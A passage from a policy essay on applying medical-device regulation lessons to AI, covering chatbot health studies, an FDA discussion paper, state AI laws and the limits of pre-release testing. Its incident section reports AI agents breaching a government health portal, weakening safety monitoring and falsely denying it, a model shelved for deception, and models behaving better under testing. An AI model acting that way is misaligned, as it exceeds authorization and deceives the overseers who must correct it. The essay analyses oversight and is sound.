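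*Directional AI Advice* (2026) does make that comparison for some outcomes, because only some patients, chosen at random, had access to a chatbot. Access made no material difference to whether patients kept appointments, bought their medicines or completed tests. Patients with access were less satisfied overall, found it harder to communicate with their doctors and were less inclined to follow medical advice. Whether that reluctance is harmful depends on whether the chatbot or the doctor was right.

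jAImes, a chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease, shows what informal testing can miss. A patient foundation had experts try it for six months, then released it without a formal validation study. According to *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, researchers later reviewed the complete record of conversations and confirmed only a few critical events. In one, a user wrote explicitly about suicide and the emergency protocol didn't start. The researchers argue that monitoring can't replace validation, because their review found the failure only after it had happened in a live system.

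A tester could have typed a suicidal message before release, but a single message might not have revealed the problem. In the ChatGPT Health test, crisis messages appeared unpredictably, and more often when patients described no specific method of suicide than when they described one. A useful test would therefore need many phrasings of the same situation. Testing that many variations is easy with software but impossible with a pacemaker.

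The evidence on chatbots also limits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption will be slow where mistakes are dangerous. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who use language models said they had used one for mental health. The argument fits prescribing better, since hospitals have been slower to let machines do that. But advice alone can also be dangerous, for example if someone with respiratory failure stays at home because a chatbot said to wait.

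### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asks for comments and changes no policy. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarizes the paper's central idea, a grid that rates software on what it does, from giving information to acting on its own, and on how bad it would be to rely on a wrong output. A program that explains what a cholesterol reading means would rank low on both scales, while one that adjusted a patient's insulin without supervision would rank high on both.

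For products that need review, the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes two steps. The maker would first test the product on standard sets of cases, then confirm the results under clinical conditions, for example by having clinicians grade the answers or by running the product in the background without showing anyone its output. Lenz considers these methods reasonable and says they essentially restate what device makers already do. The difficulty will be deciding how many cases are enough.

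The standard of comparison could matter as much as the tests. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two options from the paper, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of a median clinician in practice. Suppose the panel's consensus defines the right answer in 100 cases, and a median clinician gives that answer in 80 and a program in 85. The program would outperform the median clinician but still disagree with the panel in 15 cases. For a person who has no doctor to see, the fair comparison is with a web search or no advice, and a program that fails both of the FDA's standards might still help.

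The FDA also asks whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, as supporters of monitoring have wanted. A pilot called TEMPO already tries a version of this. Participating companies can collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorization, according to MedTech Dive. One of them, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone with an AI voice.

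The drug record gives reason to doubt that companies would keep their side of the bargain. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later they had completed 26, or 31%. A company has far less reason to finish a study once its product is on sale. Lenz adds that the FDA's device center has suggested this bargain before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. An authorization that expires, like the one Lee's group proposed for AI devices, would give the company a strong reason to finish by a deadline.

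Many products will run on a model that another company built. The FDA would evaluate the finished product, not the model, as the AI Now Institute recommended. Model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their systems for device makers to cite. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing this information would not authorize the model for any medical use. The information would help reviewers only if developers chose to file it. The paper also raises the question of how a device maker would learn that the model in its product had changed.

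The paper says little about the products that most people use. Covington notes that it doesn't settle which generative AI functions count as devices, which gives companies a reason to stick to unregulated products. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are concentrating on administrative tools until the FDA explains what it wants, because "No one really wants to be the guinea pig." Slowing some products but not others can make patients less safe. If a company has to run a clinical study for a product it calls a diagnostic aid, but not for a general chatbot that answers the same question, more patients will get their answers from the untested chatbot.

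More than 500 comments had come in when RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, published *GenAI*. According to Taylor, the FDA has made draft guidance on generative AI a priority for fiscal year 2027, but formal rules may be a long way off. Covington notes that key guidance took years to arrive after a similar 2019 paper on AI devices.

### What checks before release have caught

AI companies already impose some friction on themselves. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

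This is the clearest case of a check before release stopping a general-purpose model. The decision went against OpenAI's commercial interest, and little was probably lost, because a later model came out in November. But nobody knows what harm it prevented, just as nobody knows how patients would have fared with the devices that the FDA refused. OpenAI also wrote the tests and set the pass mark. Epic's sepsis model passed Epic's own test, but failed when Michigan used a better definition of sepsis.

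Outside testers can find flaws that a company misses. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attack that exploited them worked about half the time and could have let an intruder take control of the user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The center could find them only because OpenAI cooperated, whereas a device maker that refuses to show the FDA its evidence can't sell its product.

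OpenAI's published incidents, by contrast, involved agents that were already running. Fortune counted 19 cases of misbehavior that the company had disclosed by mid-October 2026, most from May or June. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Information Age, the Australian government didn't hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident unacceptable. ABC News reported two more cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied having done so.

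These cases suggest that checks before release miss behavior that matters. They don't prove that the company's tests are poor, because, like reports in MAUDE, they come without a count of how often the product was used. Some of the danger may also arise before release, where no release rule would apply. A company can run a powerful model on its own computers for months before selling it, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that someone could steal the weights during that time. They raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs. A prototype pacemaker on a laboratory shelf poses no comparable danger, so the device record doesn't help us judge such a rule.

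### What state laws require

Three American states have passed laws that apply to the largest AI developers. The trade publication The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster describe the laws' main requirements.

| State law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, reports of critical incidents within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
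| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

These laws mostly require disclosure, reporting and audits, and they let developers decide whether to release a model. They lack what Carpenter and Ezell call the veto, so they are closer to the device rules that apply after sale than to premarket review. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue because the act covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

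The device record suggests two improvements to incident reports. More than half of the summary reports that device makers filed identified no problem with the device or its use, and almost none of the FDA's data show how many people were using a product. AI developers can more easily supply both kinds of information, because a company that hosts a model knows which version was running and how many sessions it handled. A state could ask for the version and session count with every report.

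Reports also have to reach people who can act on them. California's law was already in force when the agent breached the Australian portal, but companies report under it to state officials, so even a prompt report would not necessarily have warned Australia. Audits are limited too, because an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety framework can't fix a framework that requires too little. Illinois's audits would be more informative if the auditors could also rerun some of the company's tests.

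### Competition, open weights and the limits of testing

Opponents of heavier rules worry most about delay and foreign competition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated framework could keep useful tools from patients, discourage investment and shift leadership in medical AI to other countries. The Chamber says miscalibration "in either direction" could cause these harms, and it supports the FDA's two-scale grid. It objects to badly designed rules, as many supporters of review would.

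Carpenter and Ezell note that AI developers might move their laboratories to countries with lighter rules, and that a dangerous model can affect people in countries that never approved it. They conclude that international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs. The history of drug regulation is encouraging, though. Europe once had looser rules than the United States, but it tightened them rather than leading American regulators to loosen theirs. Companies would also gain little by moving if a rule applied to sales, because foreign developers would need the same approval to sell to American customers.

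Published weights weaken that reply, because people can download a foreign model without buying anything. A regulator could still stop hospitals from using an unapproved model in a medical product, as it can with an unapproved scanner, but it couldn't stop individuals from using the model. Training the most capable models takes large data centers, which regulators can look for, but Carpenter and Ezell note that cheaper training methods may let many small groups train such models.

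Supporters of open weights also make a safety argument. Anyone can examine a published model, so finding a weakness doesn't depend on one company deciding to look for it. A hospital can also keep running the exact version that it tested, while a hosted model may change without the hospital noticing. For a medical product, this solves much of the problem of frequent new versions. But people who want to misuse the model get the same stable copy and can train it to ignore its safeguards.

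Tests can be poor predictors of how a product behaves in use, which is a problem for both sides. The Ada Lovelace Institute, whose own proposal would rely heavily on testing, later reviewed the research and interviewed developers and testers. It concluded that evaluations are useful but can't establish by themselves that a product is safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. Carpenter and Ezell add that a model, unlike an ordinary device, may learn to behave better during testing than it does afterwards. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that cut emissions only during official tests, and researchers exposed it by measuring the cars on the road.

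Developers could use the same remedy for chatbots. They could run a new version on a sample of real conversations, with the users' consent, and have doctors grade its answers before any user saw them. This is how the London team caught the faulty cutoff in Google's breast-screening program. This kind of test wouldn't work as well for agents, because each action changes what happens next, and an agent that only pretends to send an email never gets the reply. To test an agent in real conditions, a developer has to let it act, which is a reason to start with a few users, narrow permissions and someone who can stop it.
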